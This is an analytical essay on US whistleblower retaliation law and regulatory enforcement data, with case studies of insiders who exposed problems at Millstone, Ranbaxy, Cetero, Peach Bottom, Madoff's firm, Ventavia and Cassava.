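The Supreme Court limited who can use the Dodd-Frank remedy in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, said the company fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. He hadn't told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. The justices ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, so Somers couldn't use its remedy either.

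The ruling fits awkwardly with the SEC's award rules. Under those rules, an employee who reports internally has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be treated as having reported on the earlier date. An employee who is fired before going to the SEC can't get double back pay under Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley still applies if the company is public. A cautious employee would therefore report to the company and the SEC at the same time, which gives the company less chance to correct the problem first.

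SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Companies often ask employees to sign such agreements, and a nervous employee may read one as a ban on talking to the government. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form under which witnesses in internal investigations could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC didn't know of anyone the form had kept from contacting its staff. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative.

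The NRC's rule similarly bars nuclear companies from using an employment contract or a settlement to stop a worker from taking safety concerns to the NRC.

### What the worker has to prove

Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends mostly on a manager's reasons, and managers rarely write down that they are firing somebody for reporting a problem. Congress responded by making the employer prove part of the case. The nuclear, Sarbanes-Oxley and food-safety laws all use the same two steps, which the Labor Department set out for Sarbanes-Oxley cases in the Federal Register (2015).

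The worker first has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other harm, even if it wasn't the main reason. To avoid liability, the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

Suppose the company lays off the engineer two months after the report, in a round of 40 job cuts. An email shows that the manager suggested adding the engineer to the list "after the trouble over the analysis." That is probably enough for the first step. The company answers that the engineer had poor performance scores. If the judge thinks it 60 percent likely that the company would have cut the engineer anyway, the engineer wins, because 60 percent falls short of the clear and convincing standard. Under the usual civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not, the company would have won.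 The company would have a much stronger defense if it had finished the list before the engineer reported anything.

The same test also screens complaints before any hearing. In *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway*, a case under a railroad law with the same wording, the DOL Administrative Review Board quotes the provision that the department may not investigate unless the worker makes a basic showing that the report contributed to the harm. The department must also stop if the employer can already meet its own burden. The worker usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had reported, so an engineer who reported anonymously may need to prove that the employer learned or guessed their identity.

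In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court settled a dispute over what a fired whistleblower must prove first. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew it, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove UBS acted with "retaliatory intent." The Supreme Court unanimously held that a worker has to show that the report contributed to the firing, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

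The ruling makes these cases easier to win but doesn't speed them up. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired him, the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time over a different part of the jury instructions, and ordered a new trial.

### The gap for drug and device workers

The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 gave food workers a federal retaliation claim much like the one nuclear workers have. It protects them when they report a suspected violation of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to their employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. But it covers only employees of companies that make, pack, transport, import or otherwise handle food. Congress added no matching section for drugs or medical devices, although the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act regulates both.

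Because the act treats dietary supplements as food, a chemist fired by a vitamin company for reporting falsified purity tests has a claim under the food law, while one fired by a cancer-drug company for the same thing doesn't. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* mentions the food law among the two dozen statutes that OSHA enforces besides its own workplace-safety law. OSHA's list has no separate law for drugs or devices, and the consumer-product law on the list excludes both from its definition of a product.

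The drug chemist has to make the complaint fit a law written for something else:

- **The False Claims Act** offers double back pay and three years to sue, but it protects efforts to stop fraud against the government. If the drug isn't on sale yet, the company can argue that the chemist was raising a scientific or regulatory problem.
- **Sarbanes-Oxley** helps if the company is publicly traded, or is a contractor to one that is, and the chemist reasonably believed that it was deceiving investors. Many drugs begin at small private companies.
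- **A law on federal contracts and grants** protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health connected with the government's money. This could help in a publicly funded trial.
- **State law** varies widely. California protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state or federal law to the government or a supervisor, while other states offer much less.

A good lawyer may well find a claim under one of these laws for the statistician who saw managers drop inconvenient measurements. But deciding whether to speak is much harder for the statistician than for the nuclear engineer, because the statistician has to decide before knowing which law applies, and may know only that the managers' conduct looks bad.

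### What happened to complaints at the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls retaliation "discrimination." In its figures for 2024, 41 percent of discrimination concerns at reactors met the NRC's initial test, which is close to the basic showing the Labor Department requires. By April 30, 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 concerns.

Most of the concerns that warranted investigation were still open, so the zero is less damning than it sounds. Out of every 100 concerns, 41 passed the initial test, and the NRC had closed about 11 of those. In roughly nine of the 11, the worker had turned down or abandoned an investigation or mediation, so the zero rests on the remaining two or so. The many withdrawals are more informative. Some of these workers may have found new jobs or settled, and others may have decided that the process wasn't worth it.

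From 2010 to 2016, according to the Better Government Association, nuclear workers filed 687 retaliation complaints with the NRC. The agency investigated about a third of them and upheld none. An NRC spokeswoman said that the agency sets a very low threshold for accepting a complaint but needs much stronger proof to find a violation, and that over a quarter of the complaints had ended in private settlements before any investigation. Both explanations are reasonable, but it is hard to believe that not one complaint in seven years was valid and provable.

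In one of those cases, the NRC's investigators did side with the worker, Marilyn Lingle, who checked scrap metal for radiation at the closed Zion plant in Illinois. Managers came to see her careful pace as a nuisance. The investigators concluded that the managers had "greatly exaggerated" their accusations against her and that her complaint was valid, but the NRC rejected those findings after a final review with agency lawyers.

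More recent results are harder to judge. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* shows that the office opened 23 discrimination investigations that year and closed 25, but not how many it substantiated. None of the five investigations the report describes in detail concerns retaliation. Earlier reports did include the number of substantiated cases, according to *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents nuclear companies. The firm also says the NRC opened an average of 40 discrimination investigations a year in the four years before the pandemic.

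Even a company that loses may not pay much. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the NRC proposed a total of $203,400 in civil penalties for violations of every kind. None was against a reactor owner. For a company that runs reactors, bad publicity or extra inspections would probably matter more than a fine of that size.

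The NRC sometimes has more success when it looks at a whole workplace. It uses the term "chilled work environment" for a place where several people believe that management discourages them from raising safety concerns. After interviewing about 75 people in the operations department at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2024, the NRC concluded that senior managers' behavior had created one. Most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command. But the agency closed that year's six retaliation concerns from the plant without substantiating any, though a third of the people who raised them chose not to continue. Interviews that establish widespread fear can't establish why a manager disciplined one particular operator.

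### What happened at the Labor Department

Workers who want compensation do somewhat better at the Labor Department, mostly because employers settle. OSHA publishes outcomes for each law, and the table shows their totals for fiscal years 2018 through 2023.

| Law | Outcomes | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or taken to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (Section 211) | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 23 (14%) |
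| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 172 (21%) |
| Food safety | 376 | 2 (1%) | 73 (19%) | 233 (62%) | 68 (18%) |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 (1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 3,422 (18%) |

In fiscal 2023, OSHA found merit in 23 of 3,649 cases (0.6 percent), and 868 (24 percent) settled. That was still the latest year on OSHA's public data page in May 2026. The Department of Labor's fiscal 2027 budget request gives newer totals but not outcomes. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, meaning that it accepted them for investigation. The merit rate excludes complaints that OSHA screens out, though many of these belonged at another agency.

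The total for all laws is a poor guide to nuclear or financial cases because nearly three-quarters of the 2023 outcomes came under OSHA's own workplace-safety law, which is weaker. Workers have only 30 days to file a complaint under it. OSHA's *How We Investigate Whistleblower Complaints under the OSH Act* (2025) explains that a "merit case" is one the agency refers to the department's lawyers, who may or may not sue, and that workers can't sue on their own. Under Section 211 or Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA can order a remedy itself, and workers can take delayed cases to court. About 11 percent of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases in the table moved to court, and OSHA's figures don't include the results.

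The administration has proposed moving enforcement of the other 24 laws, including the three in the table, from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. The department argues that complaints under these laws make up about 30 percent of the total and slow down workplace-safety cases. The budget request would cut OSHA's whistleblower staff from 114 to 76. A nuclear or fraud case might go faster in an office that isn't swamped with workplace-safety complaints, but only if the new office gets enough investigators who understand such cases.

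### Why so few workers win

A merit rate of 1 percent could mean that most complaints are weak. Employees sometimes lose their jobs for ordinary reasons soon after reporting something, and a retaliation complaint is easy to file. The low rate could also mean that investigators do a poor job, or that employers settle the strong cases before anyone rules on them.

The published figures can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose that of 100 complaints, one succeeded and 24 were settled. OSHA would publish the same percentages whether 30 or 60 of the complaints were valid. If 30 were valid and employers settled only valid ones, 25 of the 30 workers with valid complaints got something. If 60 were valid and only 14 of the settlements went to workers with valid complaints, 15 of those 60 got something.

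In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general reviewed OSHA's whistleblower case files and found that 80 percent of the investigations were inadequate, according to *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*, a press release from PEER, a group that supports public employees who report environmental problems. Investigators had often skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses. The version at Common Dreams (2010) reports that, of the more than 1,200 investigations in the audit, workers won 2 percent and settled 21 percent. Those rates are close to the recent ones. The audit is strong evidence that poor investigation kept those rates down at the time, but weaker evidence about OSHA today.

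A settlement can be good for the worker but leave the regulator without its best source. Billie Garde, a lawyer who has represented nuclear whistleblowers for decades, told the Better Government Association that workers who settle often take back pay and agree to leave or to stop talking about the safety problem. The company can't stop them from talking to the NRC, and the NRC still has to look into the problem. But Garde said the problem often gets less attention once the person who raised it is gone.

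Surveys suggest that many more people suffer retaliation than file a claim. In 2020 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit group, found that 79 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. The increase is too steep to take at face value, and the survey included harms milder than dismissal, such as being left out of decisions. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that, in large corporate frauds, 82 percent of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Those were prominent cases, so the figure is probably too high for employees who make an ordinary report to a supervisor, though it may be about right for insiders who expose a major fraud.

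### Whether protection changes behavior

A law can work even if few people win under it, because employers may behave better when they know that a worker could sue. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) tested this with state laws. American employers can normally fire people for almost any reason, but many states adopted an exception that forbids firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially after states adopted the exception, which accounts for 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The study can't separate out the effect of whistleblowing, since the exception also protected injured workers who filed claims. Still, it is good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can make workplaces safer even if few workers win.

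Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied whether fear of retaliation keeps workers from reporting. Losing a job hurts less when unemployment benefits are higher, so they looked at what happened after large increases in those benefits. Workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were sound. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. This supports the idea that fear had been keeping people quiet.

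The result may not apply well to the people who know what a submission leaves out. Workers who complain about a missing guardrail can easily see and photograph the problem, and they may need only a few months' support to find similar work. An engineer or statistician has more to lose. California, for example, has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, about 12 percent of the weekly pay of someone earning $200,000 a year. Specialists may also have only a handful of possible employers, so one bad reference could cost them far more than a few months' pay.

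## Cases in which insiders revealed what submissions hid

Some specialists report problems despite the risk to their careers, and a few of their cases are well documented. At the Millstone nuclear plant, the drugmaker Ranbaxy and the testing company Cetero, reports from staff led regulators to evidence that was false or didn't match what the company did. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant and Bernard Madoff's investment firm, officials received good warnings but failed to confirm them. Complaints about the vaccine trial contractor Ventavia and the drug company Cassava had mixed results.

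### Refueling at Millstone

When a reactor shuts down for refueling, workers move used fuel into a deep pool of water. The fuel still gives off heat, though less each day, so the load on the pool's cooling system depends on how much fuel they move and how soon after shutdown. Northeast Utilities, the owner of Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, had described a normal refueling in its Final Safety Analysis Report, the main document in which a plant owner explains to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) why a plant is safe. In that description, workers moved only part of the fuel, after letting it cool for a set time. In practice, they routinely moved all of it and sometimes started early.

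George Galatis, an engineer at the plant, became alarmed about this in March 1992, according to The Nation's *Fixing America's Nuclear Waste Storage Problem*. He spent the next two years trying to get managers to act. Time's *Nuclear Warriors* describes two memos from March 1994 that supported Galatis, criticized the utility's slow response to him and suggested rewarding him. Managers set up another task force but didn't modify the cooling system.

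NRC investigators began looking into the practice in 1994. In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the agency. According to the NRC's summary (1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its license for about 20 years and had obtained earlier license changes through false statements. They also asked the NRC to reject a new amendment on refueling.

In a letter to a senator, the chairman of the NRC (1995) acknowledged that regional staff had known the plant was unloading its whole core. The agency's inspector general found that the resident inspectors weren't familiar with the relevant parts of the safety analysis and so didn't realize that the practice departed from it. The NRC therefore already had the safety analysis and knew about the practice, and Galatis connected the two. An insider can be useful even when nothing is hidden, because a regulator's staff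 may never compare a long document with what they see at the plant.

Galatis won only part of what he wanted. In November 1995 the NRC (1995) approved the amendment, which allowed whole-core unloading with new safeguards, but it later cited the company for four violations. In its notice, the agency found that the company had acted in "careless disregard" of requirements by moving fuel too early without the proper analysis and by using unapproved arrangements to help cool the pool. The company had also twice given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information.

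The NRC concluded that the violations had no safety significance because the plant had always kept an adequate margin. If so, Galatis exposed a serious breach of the rules but not an imminent accident. The company still deserves little credit for the margin, since it hadn't done the analysis needed to show it existed. The complaint also applied well beyond Millstone. When the NRC reviewed refueling across the industry, it found that nine sites with 15 reactors had to change their practices or their license documents.

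Millstone Unit 1 never ran again after the refueling shutdown of November 1995, and its owner retired it in 1998. Galatis's complaint was only one reason. Later reviews found many other mismatches between Millstone's plants and their documents.

### Test dates at Ranbaxy

A drug company has to show that its product will still work on its expiration date. It stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at intervals, perhaps after three, six and twelve months. Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, sent the FDA results from such tests in its annual reports. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary admitted in its plea agreement that staff had carried out some tests weeks or months after the reported dates. Some tests that should have been months apart took place on the same day or within a few days.

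False test dates can hide a defective drug. If a chemist tests the same batch three times in one week but records the tests as spread over a year, the results will barely change, even if the drug has been breaking down. A reviewer would see a stable product and have no reason to ask for the laboratory's original records.

Dinesh Thakur could see more because he managed project and research information at Ranbaxy. According to the Associated Press's *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), he said the company had been told of the problems and that he went to the authorities when it failed to fix them. The US investigation began in 2005. FDA inspectors visited the factories, and in 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs. In 2009 it used its policy on untruthful applications to stop reviewing new drugs from one of the plants. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker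 of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that Thakur had also filed a qui tam suit in 2007, which stayed secret until the day of the guilty plea.

That day was May 13, 2013. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) records $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. The law firm Skadden (2013) gives the details: the subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA. The federal government received $231.8 million of the civil money and the states received the rest. About $48.6 million of the federal share went to Thakur, which is

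$48.6 million ÷ $231.8 million ≈ 21 percent

That is near the middle of the usual range for a case the government joins. It is just under 10 percent of the $500 million reported in headlines, partly because his share didn't apply to the criminal penalties.

Ranbaxy's guilty plea is among the strongest evidence a case history can offer, but it covers less than Thakur, the whistleblower, alleged. His lawyers at Stein Mitchell (2013) described systematic violations of manufacturing and laboratory rules, while the plea concerned particular drugs from two factories. The case also took eight years, and Reuters (2013) noted that Ranbaxy had set aside the $500 million in December 2011. In the meantime, patients depended on the FDA's inspections and import controls.

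### Other companies' data at Cetero

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually doesn't have to repeat the original trials. Instead, it can run a bioequivalence test, in which volunteers take the generic and the brand-name version at different times and the company compares how much of the drug reaches their blood. Many companies hired Cetero Research to do the laboratory work at its site in Houston, where chemists extracted the drug from blood samples and measured it. The clients then put the results in their submissions to the FDA.

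A former chemist at a Houston laboratory complained that the company was tampering with records and manipulating test data. According to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, three FDA agents went there on May 3, 2010, to investigate. Their leader, Patrick Stone, had visited many times over the previous decade for routine inspections. Because the same inspector made both kinds of visit, the case is unusually good evidence that the tip made the difference, by showing him which records to distrust.

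The FDA (2010) listed "falsified source records" as its first finding and said that sample extraction records in numerous studies were false. Part of the proof came from comparing the laboratory's paperwork with evidence of who had been in the building. The agency counted at least 1,900 instances in which the chemist named in the records wasn't there at the time.

CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA’s actions ‘difficult to understand’* reports Cetero's milder account, that six chemists had changed the dates of their work to collect weekend pay. Changing the dates alone might have left the measurements correct. But after a second inspection in December 2010 and an outside audit, the FDA concluded that staff had also manipulated samples, which could have changed the results.

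Cetero also said that it had reported the problem to the FDA and heard nothing back. According to Clinical Research News' *Cetero Responds to FDA Letter* (2011), the company said it sent the agency monthly updates during an 18-month investigation. This doesn't contradict the chemist's account, since the FDA's list of findings describes the company's investigation as a response to the complaint. The company's grievance about the delay has some merit. The FDA received the complaint in June 2009, but its inspectors came 11 months later and it didn't warn the public until July 2011. Cetero's suspect studies continued through June 2010, a year after the FDA first heard of the problem.

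In April 2012 the FDA told Cetero's clients that they might have to repeat or confirm their studies (Gaffney, 2012, *Companies Who Dealt With Cetero Must Repeat or Confirm Some Bioanalytical Studies*). The FDA refused to name the about 100 affected drugs, saying this would reveal confidential business information, but ProPublica's *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know* identified six, including an injected cancer drug and a generic ibuprofen. The FDA withdrew none of the affected drugs, and Cetero eventually went out of business.

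Repeating the tests was a reasonable remedy, because a drug can be good even if its test was faked. But the secrecy kept doctors and patients from knowing which drugs were waiting for new tests. The case also shows that one dishonest laboratory can make the submissions of dozens of companies unreliable, even if those companies knew nothing about the fraud.

### Sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 a former manager of the guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards were sleeping on duty. Exelon owned the plant, and the contractor Wackenhut supplied the guards. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what happened to the letter.

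The manager had explained that the sleeping guards escaped notice because supervisors checked on them by radio and colleagues woke them in time to answer. He warned that guards would keep quiet in interviews because they feared retaliation, and he suggested secretly installing cameras in the guard towers and the "staging area," a room where guards waited between patrols. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell either company about the letter.

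An engineer in the NRC's regional office looked up the plant's history and found three allegations from 2005 about its guards, including one about sleeping in the towers. The NRC had substantiated none of them. He later admitted that this may have made him take the new letter less seriously. It should have made little difference, given how hard the guards were to catch. Suppose there had been a 50 percent chance that guards were sleeping, and each earlier check had a 10 percent chance of catching them. After three checks that found nothing, the probability would still be

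(0.5 × 0.9³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5) ≈ 42 percent

The regional review board decided to ask Exelon to investigate. The NRC's request left out the radio trick and the suggestion to watch the staging area. NRC inspectors began a five-day security inspection at the plant on April 30, the date of the request, but nobody told them to look for sleeping guards.

Exelon's two investigators reviewed policies and work hours and interviewed five managers and nine guards. They didn't speak to anyone from the team that was later found sleeping, and they never visited the staging area. Exelon replied on May 30 that it couldn't substantiate the concerns. It listed "random observations" of guards in the towers among its safeguards, although NRC staff believed nobody could approach a tower without alerting the guard inside. The staff made a phone call about the radio checks but relied mainly on Exelon's description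 of its safeguards, even though the allegation was that those safeguards didn't work. They closed the file on August 22.

On September 10 a television reporter from WCBS in New York called the NRC to say he had a video of the guards. He gave fewer details than the manager had, but the review board met that day and now treated the matter as potentially significant. In November a special inspection team confirmed that a guard had filmed 10 colleagues on four occasions between March and August. Those filmed were in the staging area, which was kept locked, with a file cabinet blocking the view from outside.

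A director in the regional office argued that a more thorough review wouldn't have changed the result, since guards denied everything to NRC inspectors even after the video appeared. More interviews probably would have failed, but the manager had predicted this and recommended cameras. He also told the inspector general that if the NRC had called him, he would have named guards who could confirm the story. The inspector general found that the region had broken the NRC's instructions by sending Exelon allegations about its own management.

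Exelon fired Wackenhut soon after the video became public, the Associated Press reported. Exelon later agreed to pay a $65,000 fine, according to an ABC News story reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2010). The NRC (2007) sent an advisory to every reactor owner and had its resident inspectors start making unannounced checks on guards. In February 2008 an internal review recommended changes to the allegation process, according to the NRC (2008). POGO, which had given the manager's letter to the inspector general, saw the case as a perfect example of the conflict of interest in such requests.

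### Madoff and the missing trades

Bernard Madoff told his clients and the SEC that his firm was investing the clients' money in shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, using money from newer clients to pay older ones their supposed profits. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* reports that for perhaps 13 of the scheme's 20 or so years, the firm made none of the trades it claimed.

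Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm in Boston, had never worked for Madoff. His employer had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. According to The Washington Times (2009), he told Congress that he needed only four hours to see that something was wrong. Madoff's returns almost never fell, and his stated strategy would have required more options than existed in the market. Markopolos first wrote to the SEC in 2000 and kept trying to alert the agency for eight years.

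In 2005 Markopolos sent the SEC a long complaint saying that Madoff might be "front-running," which means using advance knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. The other possibility, which Markopolos thought "highly likely," was that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. At the time the SEC could pay rewards only for tips about insider trading. Markopolos noted in the complaint that he might qualify for one if Madoff was front-running but would get nothing if it was a Ponzi scheme.

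The SEC's investigators concentrated on front-running. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that when they wanted to look further, their bosses discouraged them and told them to "keep your eyes on the prize." In 2006 Madoff testified under oath and gave staff the number of his account at the central depository, where US shares are held. The depository's records would have shown almost none of the shares he claimed to own. Madoff expected the SEC to check them and thought he would be caught, but the staff never followed through.

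The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes his finding that the complaints gave the agency "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation. The inspector general found no evidence of improper influence by senior officials. The staff were mostly inexperienced and failed to check Madoff's answers with anyone outside his firm. The scheme ended in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had and he confessed. He pleaded guilty to 11 crimes, including perjury and false filings with the SEC, and received a 150-year sentence.

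Larger awards wouldn't have fixed the SEC's failure to act on Markopolos's warnings, because he reported without any real prospect of payment. But they might have persuaded one of Madoff's employees to come forward. Several had spent years fabricating trading records, and none is known to have told the SEC. An insider with those records would have been harder to ignore than an outsider with an argument about options, though the agency's handling of Markopolos doesn't inspire much confidence that it would have acted.

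### A dispute over a vaccine trial

Pfizer tested its COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 on about 44,000 people at more than 150 sites. It hired a Texas company, Ventavia, to run three of them. The trial court's order in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* sets out what Brook Jackson says she saw after joining the company as a regional director on September 8, 2020. She alleged that staff had falsified data, injected people who weren't eligible and failed to report side effects properly. She also alleged that they had left papers lying out that could reveal who got the vaccine and who got the placebo.

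Jackson told her supervisors almost every day. On September 17 she urged them to stop enrolling patients, and the company did so that day. On September 25 she called the FDA. Ventavia fired her within hours, saying she was "not a good fit," and resumed enrolling the next business day. FDA staff later spoke to her for several hours but never inspected the Ventavia sites. The agency authorized the vaccine for emergency use on December 11.

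*Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial* (Thacker, 2021) made Jackson's account public. The BMJ published the companies' answers in *Responses to BMJ investigation*. Ventavia had told other news outlets that Jackson didn't work on the Pfizer trial, but The BMJ's editors had reviewed documents showing that she did. Pfizer said it had received an anonymous complaint in September 2020, corrected problems where necessary and found nothing that would invalidate the data. It didn't say whether it had included Ventavia's patients in its analysis. The FDA said it had full confidence in the data.

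The FDA's confidence that the vaccine worked seems justified even if everything Jackson says about the sites is true. In the main analysis, 162 people who got the placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 who got the vaccine. The FDA wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. The vaccine would have fallen below that standard if the vaccinated group had about 81 cases, 73 more than Pfizer reported. Ventavia had enrolled a little over 1,000 people when Jackson complained, roughly half of whom would have received the vaccine. Its staff would therefore have had to miss COVID-19 in about 15 percent of their vaccinated patients, while fewer than 1 percent of the trial's placebo patients fell ill. Another former employee told The BMJ that Ventavia later recruited many more people, but even with 3,000 patients, the figure would be about 5 percent.

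This calculation doesn't settle the allegations about side effects, because a rare reaction may produce only a few cases in a whole trial, and missing one or two at a single site can matter. It also doesn't explain why the FDA didn't visit the three Texas sites. The agency had a named witness with photographs, and an inspection would have been a cheap way to settle the question.

Jackson filed a qui tam suit in January 2021. The government declined to join the suit and in 2024 asked the court to dismiss it. Government lawyers doubted the suit's merits, wanted to avoid the burden of producing evidence and considered the case inconsistent with public health policy. They also pointed out that the FDA had known of her allegations before it authorized the vaccine. The trial judge dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in full on November 13, 2026 (Willett, 2026).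 No court has ruled on whether her account of the sites is true.

Jackson also lost her retaliation claim under the False Claims Act. The law professor Dorit Reiss writes in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* (2026) that the appeals court concluded Jackson hadn't alleged protected activity related to fraud or shown that her employer knew of any. Her complaints at work had been about trial rules and patient safety. The case shows a gap in federal law for drug workers, who can warn managers about a trial, call the FDA and lose their jobs the same day without having a federal claim that survives.

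### Cassava and the short sellers

In September 2020 Cassava Sciences announced that its experimental Alzheimer's drug had done well in a small trial. According to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava, former execs ink SEC deal to resolve allegations*, the company reported that cognition improved by up to 46 percent compared with placebo, and then raised $260 million from investors.

In August 2021 a lawyer petitioned the FDA to halt trials of Cassava's drug. His clients, whose names soon became public, were two scientists, David Bredt and Geoffrey Pitt. They argued that some published images from the research behind the drug looked manipulated. They also questioned a second analysis of the trial's samples, which had produced much better results than the first. Both men had sold Cassava's stock short, so they would profit if their allegations lowered its price. The FDA denied the petition in 2022, saying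 that a petition wasn't the proper way to request an investigation.

In September 2024 the SEC (2024) announced that Cassava and two former executives would pay more than $40 million to settle charges that they had misled investors. In its complaint, the SEC (2024) alleged that the announced results were misleading in five ways. Cassava had said that the laboratory work was done "under blinded conditions," meaning that the people measuring the samples didn't know which patients had taken the drug. According to the SEC, Hoau-Yan Wang, the scientist who did the work, had information he could use to find out. The agency also alleged that an executive who knew which patients had taken the drug removed 40 percent of the participants from an analysis of memory. The company, the executives and Wang settled without admitting or denying the charges. The drug failed in a much larger trial two months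 later.

The two scientists' bets gave them a reason to exaggerate, but also a reason to spend weeks studying images that nobody was paying them to check. Anyone could judge the images without trusting the scientists. But the scientists couldn't see who had access to the list of patients or who had removed participants from the analysis. The SEC, which could demand the company's records, found out. Outsiders with a financial interest can therefore be good at finding a reason to investigate, as long as the agency then investigates for itself. However, the scientists' petition came 11 months after the announcement, by which time investors had already put in much of their money.

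### Where the reports got stuck

Seven cases are enough to show that each link in the chain of detection can fail separately.

| Case | Agency first warned | What confirmed the problem | Time to confirmation | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone | By 1994 | Refueling practice compared with the safety analysis | About a year or more | NRC staff didn't know the document well enough |
| Ranbaxy | 2005 | Factory inspections and laboratory records | About 3 years to the import ban, 8 to the plea | Slow action |
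| Cetero | June 2009 | Laboratory records compared with evidence of who was present | 11 months to the first inspection | Slow action |
| Peach Bottom | March 2007 | A guard's video | 8 months | Verification, left to the plant's owner |
| Madoff | 1992 | His own confession | 16 years | Verification |
| Ventavia | September 2020 | Nothing; the FDA didn't inspect | Unresolved | Verification |
| Cassava | August 2021 | Company records obtained by the SEC | About 3 years | Knowledge, since the petitioners were outsiders |

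In the cases that agencies confirmed, the proof usually came from something the company hadn't prepared for the regulator, such as a raw laboratory record or a colleague's video. At Peach Bottom and in the Madoff case, officials asked the accused for an explanation and found it reasonable. This suggests that people who handle tips should look first for a record that the accused could not easily have changed. The cases can only suggest this, because they became famous for their outcomes. Agencies may also have accepted many true explanations from companies in cases that nobody writes about.

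For the same reason, no collection of cases can show how often insiders reveal a flaw. If 20 cases come to light in an industry, insiders might have exposed 80 percent of 25 serious flaws or 2 percent of 1,000. The case histories would read the same either way, because a flaw that nobody reports leaves no case to study. Famous cases probably also make whistleblowers look more reliable than they are, because mistaken tips rarely make the news. Agencies keep records of the tips that led nowhere, so their records are a better source for how often tips turn out to be right.

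## What the agencies' own records show

Of the three agencies, only the NRC regularly publishes how often the reports it receives turn out to be right. The SEC counts tips and awards but not how many tips were true. The FDA publishes no agency-wide total of whistleblower tips.

### How often nuclear allegations are right

According to the NRC's trends report for 2024, the agency received 261 allegations that year about reactors, users of radioactive materials and their suppliers, compared with 268 in 2023. Both totals are near the top of the 2020 to 2024 range of about 170 to 270. The totals exclude complaints about the many users of radioactive materials that 39 states regulate under agreements with the NRC, which passes those complaints on to the states. The 13 state programs the NRC reviewed in 2024 received 182 allegations in a year.

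Over the five years, the NRC found that about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about materials were at least partly true.

The gap between the two rates probably has more to do with what people report than with how honest they are. Many materials allegations in recent years came from consumers who had seen radioactive products, such as gunsights, for sale on the internet, and an official can check a web listing in minutes. At reactors, the largest single category is retaliation, which the NRC almost never upholds. If a quarter of reactor concerns were about retaliation and all of those failed, the rate for everything else would be

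22 ÷ 75 ≈ 29 percent

An unsubstantiated concern may also be true, as the warning about sleeping guards at Peach Bottom was.

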